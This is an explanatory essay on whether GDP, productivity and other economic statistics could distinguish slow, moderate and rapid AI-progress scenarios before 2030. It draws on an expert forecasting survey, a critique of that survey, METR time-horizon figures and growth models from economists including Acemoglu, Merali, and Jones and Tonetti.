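# Can economic indicators tell slow from rapid AI progress before 2030?

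## The three scenarios and what an indicator must do to tell them apart

Forecasters often describe artificial intelligence (AI) in 2030 using slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, which differ in what AI systems will be able to do by then, whereas economic statistics measure what people and firms produce and how much they work. If AI systems come to do most office work as well as people can, the economy should eventually look different. But someone could use the usual economic figures to tell slow from rapid progress before 2030 only if the figures differed enough between the two scenarios, and early enough.

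Most of the relevant numbers come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Karger works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Kuusela at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting surveys. The team wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked several hundred people to forecast the US economy under each.

### What AI can do in each scenario

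The full descriptions are several paragraphs each and cover topics from hit songs to holiday bookings. The markers for research, software and robots are the easiest to check.

| Scenario | Research | Software work | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI reviews the literature as well as a good PhD student, but rarely solves a hard problem in a new way | AI handles about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Some household robots make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional human help |
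| Moderate | Autonomous labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances, for instance in solar cells | AI handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Robots do the same chores in any US home, unaided and at human speed |
| Rapid | AI researchers squeeze years of work into months or even days | No human freelancer does better than AI | Robots do the chores in any home in the world, plumbing repairs included, faster than most people |

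A capability counts only if some AI system passes tests of both cost and reliability. The computing can cost no more than a suitable professional would be paid, at 2025 salaries, for spending the same time on the task. The system must also usually be at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living. These tests exclude a lot of what makes the news, such as a demonstration that works one time in five. The system doesn't have to be in use, however. Karger and colleagues told their respondents to judge what AI can do, even if regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep a capability out of use.

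### Who answered, and what they said

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (people who work at AI companies or on AI policy), 38 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Respondents needed eight hours on average. The experts earned $100 an hour, but only a small fraction of the 4,866 experts the team contacted took part. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and region.

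On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical of rapid progress (45.0% slow, 12.6% rapid) and the public a little less (18.1% rapid). Economists disagreed a lot among themselves, with a quarter giving the slow scenario about 17% or less and another quarter giving it 60% or more.

Respondents were asked to imagine a panel of experts voting at the end of 2030 on which scenario best matches the world, and to estimate how likely each scenario was to get the most votes. The 14% therefore depends on both how AI progresses and how experts will classify that progress. The question also included an earlier panel's figures of 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. These may have influenced the economists' figure for the moderate scenario, which is very close to the earlier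 one, though their figures for the other two scenarios are well away from the panel's.

In February 2026, members of FRI's monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) took a shortened version of the same survey. The median LEAP economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with 10% for the median economist in the main sample. LEAP members answered later than most of the main sample, so economists may have changed their views in response to news. The gap may also reflect differences between the people in the two samples. The two groups still made nearly the same economic forecasts, an early hint that expecting rapid AI progress and expecting rapid economic growth are separate beliefs.

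### The dispute over the slow scenario

LEAP used an earlier version of the three scenarios in 2025. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Yarrow, 2025), a detailed post on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion site, makes two separate criticisms of that version.

One criticism was that even the slowest of the three scenarios assumed too much progress. In it, AI does half of all day-long freelance coding jobs and resolves most customer complaints. Yarrow called this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of what people can). Respondents could not choose a scenario in which progress stalls, which might have pushed everyone's answers upward.

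One of the LEAP report's authors, speaking personally and not for FRI, replied that respondents only had to pick the *best* match, so a stalled world would count as slow, and that adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. The author also said some people had told the team the opposite of what Yarrow said, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI, added that respondents gave the slow scenario fairly little weight, so they can't have thought it a high bar. Yarrow answered that nobody can detect a framing effect from one wording of a question, and this seems right. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2047 when asked about "tasks", but by 2116 when asked about "occupations".

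Yarrow also objected that FRI had confused vote shares with probabilities. LEAP had asked what *percentage of panelists* would choose each scenario, but FRI reported the answers as probabilities, such as a "23% chance" of rapid progress. These are different quantities, just as a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote does not have a 55% chance of winning. The LEAP author at first defended the practice, arguing that the panel's eventual judgement would determine which scenario had occurred anyway. Yarrow asked whether someone who sees a 51% chance of a transformation so total and unmistakable that every panelist would choose "rapid" should answer 51 or 100. FRI conceded in December 2025 and reworded both the report and its announcement.

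Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities directly, so the arithmetic complaint does not apply to the 14%. But they kept the scenario text almost word for word, so the complaint about the floor still applies, and it also affects how to read the economic forecasts. "Slow" has to cover everything from the world in the table down to complete stagnation, but respondents were shown the more capable version when they forecast the economy.

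### Which markers AI had met by late 2026

Progress in software can at least be measured. METR, a research organisation, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Karger and colleagues give the figure for August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5. By February 2026 it had reached 12 hours, up from about 4 minutes in March 2024, according to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Part of the rise since August comes from a new set of tasks, on which METR re-scored GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes (*Time Horizon 1.1*, January 2026). Even measured from that higher score, the figure more than tripled in half a year. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks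 give unreliable measurements beyond that length.

The marker for the slow scenario is AI doing half of all eight-hour jobs, and on this measure AI arguably passed it in early 2026. The Government Office for Science points out that the tasks are specific and the success rate is partial, so the result doesn't carry over to work in general. Succeeding on half of attempts is also different from doing half of all jobs as dependably as a professional, because a client who can't tell which attempts failed has to check them all.

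The marker for the moderate scenario is that AI can complete almost all jobs of up to five days, or about forty working hours. METR's tasks are too short to test this, and a 50% success rate would be the wrong test for it.

Household robots seem much further off. Yarrow noted in December 2025 that users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who tend to expect fast AI progress, did not expect robots that could do a range of chores until mid-2032. The comparison is loose, because the slow scenario's robot may be clumsy and may need help. But it suggests that robotics in 2030 could fall short even of the slow scenario while software exceeds it. Both sides would then be partly right, Yarrow about robots and the people who thought the slow scenario had nearly arrived about software.

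This unevenness is a problem for the labels. Suppose that by the end of 2030 AI outperforms every freelance programmer and speeds up laboratories somewhat, but still can't empty a dishwasher. A panel would probably vote "moderate", as it would if everything had advanced at the same middling pace. But the first world would have upheaval in offices and very little in warehouses or care homes, so its statistics would look different. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people forecasting for the "rapid" scenario may have had different mixtures in mind. Most respondents who departed from the literal text did so in the same direction, towards faster cognitive AI and slower robots, which limits the inconsistency between their forecasts. It also means that their "rapid" forecasts are partly forecasts for a world without the robots that scenario describes.

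### From capability to a published number

Suppose that in 2028 an AI system becomes able to do a bookkeeper's work cheaply and reliably. At first no economic figure changes. Accounting firms have to learn about the system, trust it and connect it to their clients' records, and some will wait for a regulator or an insurer. This adoption can take years. The firms then have to use the system to serve the same clients with fewer hours of work, or to take on more clients. Output, or output per hour, changes only then. Finally, a statistical agency has to collect the data and publish an estimate, which it will later revise.

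*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, gives delays along this chain as a leading reason why the economists surveyed expect much better AI but only a slightly different economy. The economists cited electrification, cars and personal computers, which spread decades before productivity rose, and pointed out that power plants and data centres take years to build.

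Their forecasts for the two scenarios get closer together along the chain. Near the start, the median economist expects generative AI to assist 8.0% of US work hours at the beginning of 2030 in the slow scenario and 24.2% in the rapid one. AI's share of US electricity use is also about three times as high in the rapid scenario, at 7.4% compared with 2.3%. At the end of the chain, annual growth is 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, and growth also varies for many other reasons.

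Economic indicators can mislead about AI progress because they also depend on how widely AI is adopted, as the UK scenarios show. The Government Office for Science describes five futures for 2030 along three capability paths. AI ends up better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks, level with most people at most of them, or better than experts at virtually all of them. The office gives no probabilities because the scenarios are meant for testing policies. Two of the five, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", share the lowest capability path. In Slow Burn, few firms adopt AI and it has little effect on the economy. In Open Frontier, many firms adopt it and considerable numbers of workers lose their jobs, although the systems are no more capable than in Slow Burn. Somebody watching only employment could easily mistake Open Frontier for a world of faster AI progress.

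### The basic measures

Four statistics come up often. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period, and "real" GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises when firms get more out of the same workers and machines. The labour force participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It excludes the armed forces and residents of institutions such as prisons and nursing homes.

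The same event can affect these indicators differently. Suppose a law firm replaces a paralegal with an AI system. If the firm serves the same clients as before, GDP doesn't change but hours worked fall, so labour productivity rises. TFP also rises, unless the system needs so much computing equipment that the extra capital offsets the saved labour. Labour force participation stays the same while the paralegal looks for work, because unemployed people count as part of the labour force, but it falls if she stops looking. If she finds another job, GDP rises, which is roughly how new technology has made countries richer in the past.

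The productivity figures in the survey also leave out general government and non-profit organisations, so AI that speeds up a tax office or a university laboratory does not directly affect the figures.

### How much a reading should change your mind

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. You multiply your prior odds by it to get your new odds.

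Suppose you are waiting for a bus and think there is a 20% chance that the drivers are on strike, which is odds of 1 to 4. Ten minutes pass with no bus. A wait this long is certain during a strike and happens on half of normal days, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds of a strike become 1 to 2, or 33%, which isn't enough to make you start walking. If half an hour passes with no bus, and a gap that long happens on only one normal day in twenty, the likelihood ratio is 20. The original odds of 1 to 4 then become 5 to 1, and the chance of a strike is 83%.

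Many economic indicators can't yet tell the scenarios apart. The economists give the rapid scenario a 14% chance, or odds of about 1 to 6. To raise that to 50%, an indicator reading would have to be about six times as probable in the rapid scenario as in the others. To raise it to 90%, the reading would have to be about 55 times as probable.

Whether an indicator can deliver that depends on how far apart the scenarios push it, compared with how much it varies anyway. In the simplest case the indicator follows a bell curve with the same spread in two scenarios, and the centres of the curves lie *d* standard deviations apart (the standard deviation being the usual measure of spread). A reading right at the centre of the rapid curve then has a likelihood ratio of

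e^(*d*²/2)

With a gap of one standard deviation, this comes to about 1.6, which is little use. Two standard deviations give about 7, and three give 90. So an indicator needs a gap of roughly two standard deviations before one typical reading can make the rapid scenario as likely as a single rival that started out six times as likely. The moderate scenario makes this harder because it has nearly half the probability and lies between the other two, so a high reading that counts against "slow" may mostly count in favour of "moderate".

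### The dates do not line up

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, but the near-term economic forecasts stop at the beginning of that year. The participation forecast is for the rate at that point, and the GDP and productivity forecasts are for average yearly growth over the five years from the start of 2025. If AI reached the rapid scenario in the autumn of 2030, the imagined panel would vote "rapid" even though the period covered by the growth forecasts had ended months earlier. New capabilities also take time to affect output, so even rapid progress has little time to show up in these indicators.

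The averaging makes this worse, because more than a third of the five years had passed by October 2026. If growth ran at 2.5% a year through 2028, it would have to reach about 6.6% in 2029 to raise the five-year average to the 3.3% that economists expect in the rapid scenario.

A world that is rapid in December 2030 would probably have had very capable systems a year or two earlier, and some firms would have been using them, so the mismatch weakens the signal without removing it. The mismatch also can't be the main reason the growth forecasts are so modest, because Karger and colleagues asked about the late 2040s too. By then a rapid world would have had well over a decade to put its AI to use, yet the median economist's growth forecast for that world rose only from 3.3% to 3.5%.

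## Why forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ so widely

The economist Tom Cunningham collected fourteen published estimates of AI's effect on growth in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). The lowest adds 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. In the highest, the world economy grows by about 30% a year, more than eight times the 3.5% in the surveyed economists' rapid scenario. Some estimates measure total factor productivity and others GDP, and a few cover Europe instead of the United States, but converting them to a common measure would not close the gap of more than 400-fold.

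Each forecast relies on a model of how AI affects output. That model determines how much the economy should differ between rapid and slow AI progress, and so whether anyone could see the difference by 2030.

### Counting tasks

The lowest figure comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a rule called Hulten's theorem. Suppose a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper. The economy can then make everything it made before for 0.1% less, and use the savings to make about 0.1% more. Adding this up over all the tasks that AI affects gives

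gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu's inputs are all modest. About 20% of US tasks are exposed to AI, according to a 2023 estimate of what language models could help with. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each, an average from early experiments with call-centre workers and writers. Labour is 57% of the cost of these tasks, so the total is

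0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

That is 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then cuts the total to 0.53%, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and later gains will have to come from harder ones.

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, put other numbers into the same formula and got 20%. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, paid more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do short professional tasks, either unaided or with one of thirteen language models. Those with a model earned 81% more per minute of work, mostly because they finished sooner. Each year of progress in the models also cut the time per task by 8%. Merali projected this trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade, and arrived at a productivity gain of 175% on exposed tasks:

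0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

This is 28 times Acemoglu's result. A factor of about four comes from dropping the 23%, on the grounds that running a language model costs very little compared with a professional's wage. This is fair, since the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm may have to pay for a custom system. The remaining factor of six or seven comes from the larger gain per task. This part is questionable, because Merali uses a 175% productivity gain where Acemoglu's formula uses a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Workers who become 175% more productive need 64% less time, and using 64% in the formula lowers the total to about 7%. Even if every exposed task became free, the formula would give only 11%.

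The experiment also gives some reason for caution about the inputs. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and Merali couldn't distinguish the gain from zero on those that required several steps with outside software. However, participants had only a chat window, and AI systems have since become much better at using software.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu but disputed his inputs, and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure. Economists disagree mostly about how many tasks AI will do and how well, which is also what separates the slow scenario from the rapid one.

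### When some tasks become free

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small cost savings. If AI makes a whole category of work nearly free, the effect on growth depends on how much production still depends on other inputs. For example, a builder who gets architectural drawings for free still has to pay for bricks and bricklayers.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. At one or above, an unlimited supply of a single task is enough to make total output unlimited. In between, every task is essential and the scarce ones hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the scarce ones "weak links". Their formula for the gain when tasks making up a share *s* of the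 economy's costs become free is

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is one, so making tasks worth 20% of output free multiplies output by 1/0.8, a 25% rise. Over five years, that would add about 4.6 percentage points a year to growth, which would be obvious, but over twenty years it would add only about 1.1 points a year, which is easy to mistake for a good decade.

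The result is very sensitive to σ, as the formula shows for three sizes of change:

| What becomes free | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | +0.7% | +2% | +6% |
| Tasks worth 20% | +8% | +25% | +95% |
| Half of all paid work (33%) | +14% | +50% | +238% |

The last row is Jones and Tonetti's rough stand-in for all work someone could do remotely on a computer. They favour a σ of 0.3, at which even free and unlimited cognitive work raises output by less than a fifth. They also cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but for substitution between capital and labour, which is not quite the same. Nobody has measured σ for tasks that AI has only just begun to do.

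Jones and Tonetti's formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so people whose work is automated contribute nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as everyone else, the 25% in the example would become 56% (1.25 × 1.25). Retraining a tax clerk as an electrician takes years, if it happens at all, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the period before 2030.

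People can be weak links even within a single task. In Merali's experiment, the strongest models working alone earned average grades above 6 out of 7 on analytical tasks, while professionals using AI averaged about 4.3 regardless of the model. Their edits improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. A firm that insists on human editing would therefore gain little quality from a better model, though it would still save time.

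### More code, slightly more software

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI has changed programming more than most work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

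This is roughly what one would expect if a release also requires deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to use it. With σ at 0.5, for example, nearly tripling the code raises releases by 30% if coding accounts for a bit over a third of the work. The 180% is a maximum, so the true share could be different. Other explanations fit too. Some of the extra code may be worthless or belong to products that weren't finished yet. The downloads suggest that customers' limited time to try new software is also a constraint, which would remain even if AI did all of the testing and planning.

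Economists could reach very different conclusions about the same AI systems depending on which measure they used. One who looked only at programmers' activity would have expected a boom, while another who looked only at downloads might have concluded that AI had no effect.

### How slowly weak links give way

Jones and Tonetti went on to simulate an economy in which firms keep automating more tasks, including research tasks. They first estimated the effects of past automation and found that better machines had helped mainly because firms kept using them for new tasks. If US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while their existing machines kept improving, their TFP growth through 2023 would have been 87% lower.

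Jones and Tonetti's estimate depends on a shaky measurement. They asked ChatGPT when businesses automated which tasks, a step they themselves call "heroic." In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth reaches only 2.5% in 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060. But this simulation starts at 4.2% a year, about double the actual growth of income per person in recent years, so the real economy was not on this path at the start. Charles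 Jones concludes more generally in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

### The case for explosive growth

Investment normally runs into diminishing returns, because a tenth excavator is little use to a crew of nine drivers. If the last weak link is gone and machines can also do the drivers' work, a new machine no longer needs a new worker, so doubling the machines doubles output.

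Full automation alone does not produce explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, that 5% of its capital wears out each year, and that it produces 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. If a fully automated economy also produced 40 cents per dollar of capital, it would reinvest 8 cents, lose 5 cents to wear, and grow by 3% a year. To grow by 30%, it would need to produce $1.75 a year per dollar of capital, or invest a much larger share of its output.

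In theory, automated research can supply the extra growth that higher forecasts predict. AI systems that do research make machines more productive, the extra output funds more research, and the cycle repeats. But discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. On Jones and Tonetti's numbers, each time the stock of ideas doubles, the next doubling takes eight times as much research, but machines also become about 17 times as productive. In a fully automated economy that spends a fixed share of its output on research, the amount of research would therefore grow faster than the amount needed for each doubling, and progress would keep speeding up.

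*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models with this feedback. In some of them growth becomes hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising until output becomes infinite on a particular date. Since output can't become infinite, some limit missing from the equations, such as energy or land, would slow growth before then.

Tom Davidson made a well-known version of the case in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. "Explosive" means that the world economy grows by about 30% a year, doubling in under three years instead of over twenty. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100, assuming someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

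The argument needs several things to be true, and people dispute all of them.

The first is that AI, with robots, can do essentially all the work. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that seem likely to stay with people for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring an old building. If 5% of tasks are never automated, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. This is a strong objection to growth that accelerates forever, but a much weaker one to a few decades of very fast growth. By the same formula, making the other 95% free multiplies output by 3.6 if σ is 0.3, or by 20 if σ is 0.5. Spread over twenty years, that is growth of 7% to 16% a year.

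Fast growth also requires building factories, power plants and mines, which takes time. The fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century peaked at around 12% a year, while copying existing technology. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to include many of these issues in a model called GATE, which gives world growth of 30% a year by 2035 under its default settings. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that adding labour frictions, investor uncertainty and underinvestment in research slowed growth less than the team expected. But GATE also implies that the best level of AI investment in 2025 was about $25 trillion, close to the entire output of the United States. Real investors spent a small fraction of that, so either they were making an enormous mistake or the model leaves out important costs. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he doesn't expect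 US growth to average 30% a year over the next ten years.

As for research, the question is whether it has weak links too. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, as Jones points out, but a person still has to choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report and found it balanced and thought-provoking, has since argued that such bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates research and development. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years however clever its designer is. (A later section covers how much AI has actually sped up AI research.)

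Finally, governments could prevent explosive growth by restricting AI systems, or the systems could prove too unreliable or dangerous to run an economy. Partly for these reasons, Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth only even odds in a world that already has the necessary AI. Epoch AI also finds it hard to justify great confidence either that explosive growth will happen or that it can't.

### Nordhaus's search for an acceleration

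William Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were driving the economy toward explosive growth, some long-run trends should already be changing. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he checked US data for several early signs, including faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital as machines replace workers, and a rising share of capital made up of computers and software.

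Most of the tests were negative, and productivity growth in particular was not accelerating. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen, but so slowly that on those trends explosive growth was still many decades away. The data predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about the current generation of AI.

Jones and Tonetti's figures allow a partial repeat of the income test. Capital's share of income in US private business was 33% in both 1975 and 2000, but had reached 42% by 2023. Nordhaus associated a rising capital share with an explosion. At the pace since 2000, however, the share would not reach 100% until the 2170s, and most of the rise came before generative AI existed. Other causes, such as large companies' greater market power, could also explain it.

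The capital-share test can also miss an acceleration, which is a more serious problem. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline simulation, growth speeds up for decades while capital's share of income hardly moves, because better machines get cheaper about as fast as firms find new tasks for them. A flat capital share in 2029 would therefore be weak evidence against a coming growth explosion.

### Do the forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

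One explanation for the dispute is that forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI will improve, and that most of the gap between their growth forecasts would disappear if they all expected the same AI progress. Karger and colleagues credit Cunningham with the clearest statement of this explanation.

Much of the spread in published estimates seems to come from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu's exposure figure and cost savings describe the language models of 2023. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the spread largely to AI researchers expecting AGI while most economists don't, and notes that the low estimates ignore future models. In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), Cunningham wrote that after two years of working on the economics of AI, he had never really asked what would happen if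 computers could do everything people can. His answer was that "things would go bananas". More economists now take the possibility seriously. A statement backed by the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic warned that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Fortune, 2026).

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that economists expect less growth largely because they treat bottlenecks, or weak links, as a serious constraint. Jones and Tonetti's results suggest that assumptions about both technology and economics matter. Changing only how fast machines improve, a technological assumption, moves their forecast from 2.5% growth in 2075 to infinite income by about 2060. With the same cognitive work made free, changing only σ, an economic assumption, raises the gain in output from 14% to 238%.

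The survey is better evidence because it specified which AI respondents should assume. The median growth forecast for the rapid scenario was still modest, and most of the disagreement about the long run was over the economic effects of capable AI, as a later section explains. If Cunningham were entirely right, forecasts for that scenario should have converged on dramatic growth. Cunningham could reply that some respondents pictured weaker robots than the scenario describes. That would explain part of the result but probably not all, since AI in that scenario also surpasses people at most cognitive work.

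### What the models imply for data before 2030

If Acemoglu is right about both the formula and the inputs, AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year, which is far too little to detect in national statistics by 2030. Even Merali's 20%, spread evenly over a decade, adds about 1.8 points a year, so the first useful evidence would be about the inputs, such as how many tasks firms give to AI and how much they save on each.

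Bottleneck models predict that some kinds of work will become much cheaper with little effect on GDP. They also predict that, with σ below one, a good or service's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper, because people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. If AI makes code nearly free and software still takes a growing share of the economy, bottlenecks in software are probably weaker than Jones and Tonetti suppose, unless the growth comes from software taking over work that people used to do.

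The economists' growth forecasts for 2030 are 1.3 percentage points a year higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. In these models, making about 6% of the economy free over five years would produce that gap if σ is 0.5. Making all cognitive work free over the same period would add more than 8% a year, or about 3.5% if σ is 0.3. The economists must therefore expect firms to use only a small part of what AI could do by 2030, or expect very tight bottlenecks, or both.

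Growth data from before 2030 can test forecasts of an early growth explosion much better than forecasts of a later one. Growth is above 6% by 2030 on Jones and Tonetti's fast path and reaches 30% in 2035 on GATE's default path. Growth of 2.5% in 2029 would be strong evidence against the fast path and some evidence against GATE's, but almost no evidence about whether an explosion will start in the 2040s. Jones and Tonetti's historical simulation includes two versions of the economy whose growth rates look the same for the next 75 years, though one eventually automates every task and explodes while the other never automates the last 3% of tasks and ends up nearly stagnant.

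## GDP growth: how much a reading would change the odds

GDP is the first place most people would look for an economic effect of AI. Karger and colleagues asked for average yearly US growth over the five years from the start of 2025. These were the median forecasts:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) |
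| AI experts | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% (2.2 to 6.5) | 2.5% (1.2 to 4.4) |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) |
| General public | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.4% (1.0 to 3.9) |

The unconditional forecast weights all three scenarios by their probability. The brackets run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the typical economist sees a 10% chance that growth in the rapid scenario averages less than 1.2% and a 10% chance of more than 5.5%. The economists were asked for these ranges only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast.

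Growth of 3.3% would be strong but not unprecedented. The US economy grew by about 4% a year from 1995 to 1999, and by 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973. The population grew faster in those postwar decades, so growth per person under rapid AI progress could match or exceed what it was then. Still, Karger and colleagues note that the country has not had a ten-year period of growth above 3.5% since 1992–2001.

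The slow scenario is similar to what other forecasters expect. Of nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared with their own, eight put growth between 1.9% and 2.1%. Growth of 2.5% would pleasantly surprise someone who starts from those forecasts, and they might credit AI for it, but the economists in the survey would find it ordinary.

People closer to the technology expect a larger gap. In the LEAP version of the survey, the median computer scientist forecast 5.0% growth in the rapid scenario, and a quarter of computer scientists forecast 9.3% or more. LEAP's economists forecast a smaller gap of 0.7 points, with 2.3% growth in the slow scenario and 3.0% in the rapid one. In the main survey, respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030. Some also doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant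 measure in such a different world.

### How much of the uncertainty depends on AI

The economists' ranges for the rapid scenario and for all scenarios together overlap almost completely. Karger and colleagues measured the overlap with a variance decomposition. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and it is useful here because it adds up:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

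The part between scenarios is the uncertainty that would go away if you knew which scenario would happen, and the part within scenarios is the uncertainty that would remain.

To calculate both parts, the team fitted two bell curves to each economist's percentiles, one for the rapid scenario and one for the unconditional forecast. They had no ranges for slow or moderate progress, so they worked out a single curve for the two combined. They could do this because an economist's unconditional forecast should be a mixture of the rapid and combined curves, weighted by the probabilities that economist gave the scenarios. The team couldn't calculate a combined curve for 7% of the economists, whose unconditional forecasts were too narrow to contain their rapid forecasts, so it left them out. It then pooled the remaining economists' curves, as if picking a scenario at random, then an economist, and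 then a growth rate from that economist's curve.

The pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points, so its variance is about 2.23. Average growth is roughly one point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two. With two groups, the variance between them is the product of their probabilities times the square of the gap:

0.14 × 0.86 × 1² ≈ 0.12

This is about a twentieth of 2.23 (5.1% exactly in the survey), and the rest is variance within the scenarios. An economist who learned today whether AI progress would be rapid would still be almost as unsure about growth as before. Knowing growth would likewise remove only about 5% of the variance in whether progress was rapid, at least for a straight-line prediction.

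The share is small only partly because economists consider the rapid scenario unlikely. If the rapid scenario and the combined slow and moderate scenarios each had a 50% chance, and nothing else changed, the share would rise only to about 8%. Treating slow and moderate as separate scenarios would raise it to between 8% and 9%, based on the median forecasts. The share is also small for the other groups of respondents, at 6.0% for AI experts, 6.1% for superforecasters and 7.0% for the public.

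For comparison, Karger and colleagues made up two forecasters who think AI matters enormously for growth. Both expect growth of 2.0% to 2.4% without rapid AI progress, but with it one expects 8% and the other 6%, and each is fairly sure of these numbers. In that example, 89% of the variance lies between the scenarios, so GDP would be an excellent indicator of AI progress.

### What the economists disagree about

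The same method can separate the doubts of each individual economist from the disagreements among them. Here is the result for growth up to 2030:

| Share of total variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement among economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Karger and colleagues use the right-hand column to test Cunningham's explanation of why forecasts differ. The economists' disagreement within scenarios is about fifty times as large as their disagreement between scenarios. If they disagreed mainly about AI, most of their disagreement would be between scenarios, because it would come from the different probabilities they give to rapid progress. The split is nearly the same for growth in the late 2040s, at 19.4% within scenarios and 0.3% between them.

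The 0.3% is less decisive than it looks, because disagreement about AI can't have much influence on growth forecasts when everyone thinks AI has little effect on growth. If one economist gives the rapid scenario a 5% chance and another gives it 25%, but both think that scenario would add one percentage point to growth, their growth forecasts differ by only 0.2 points.

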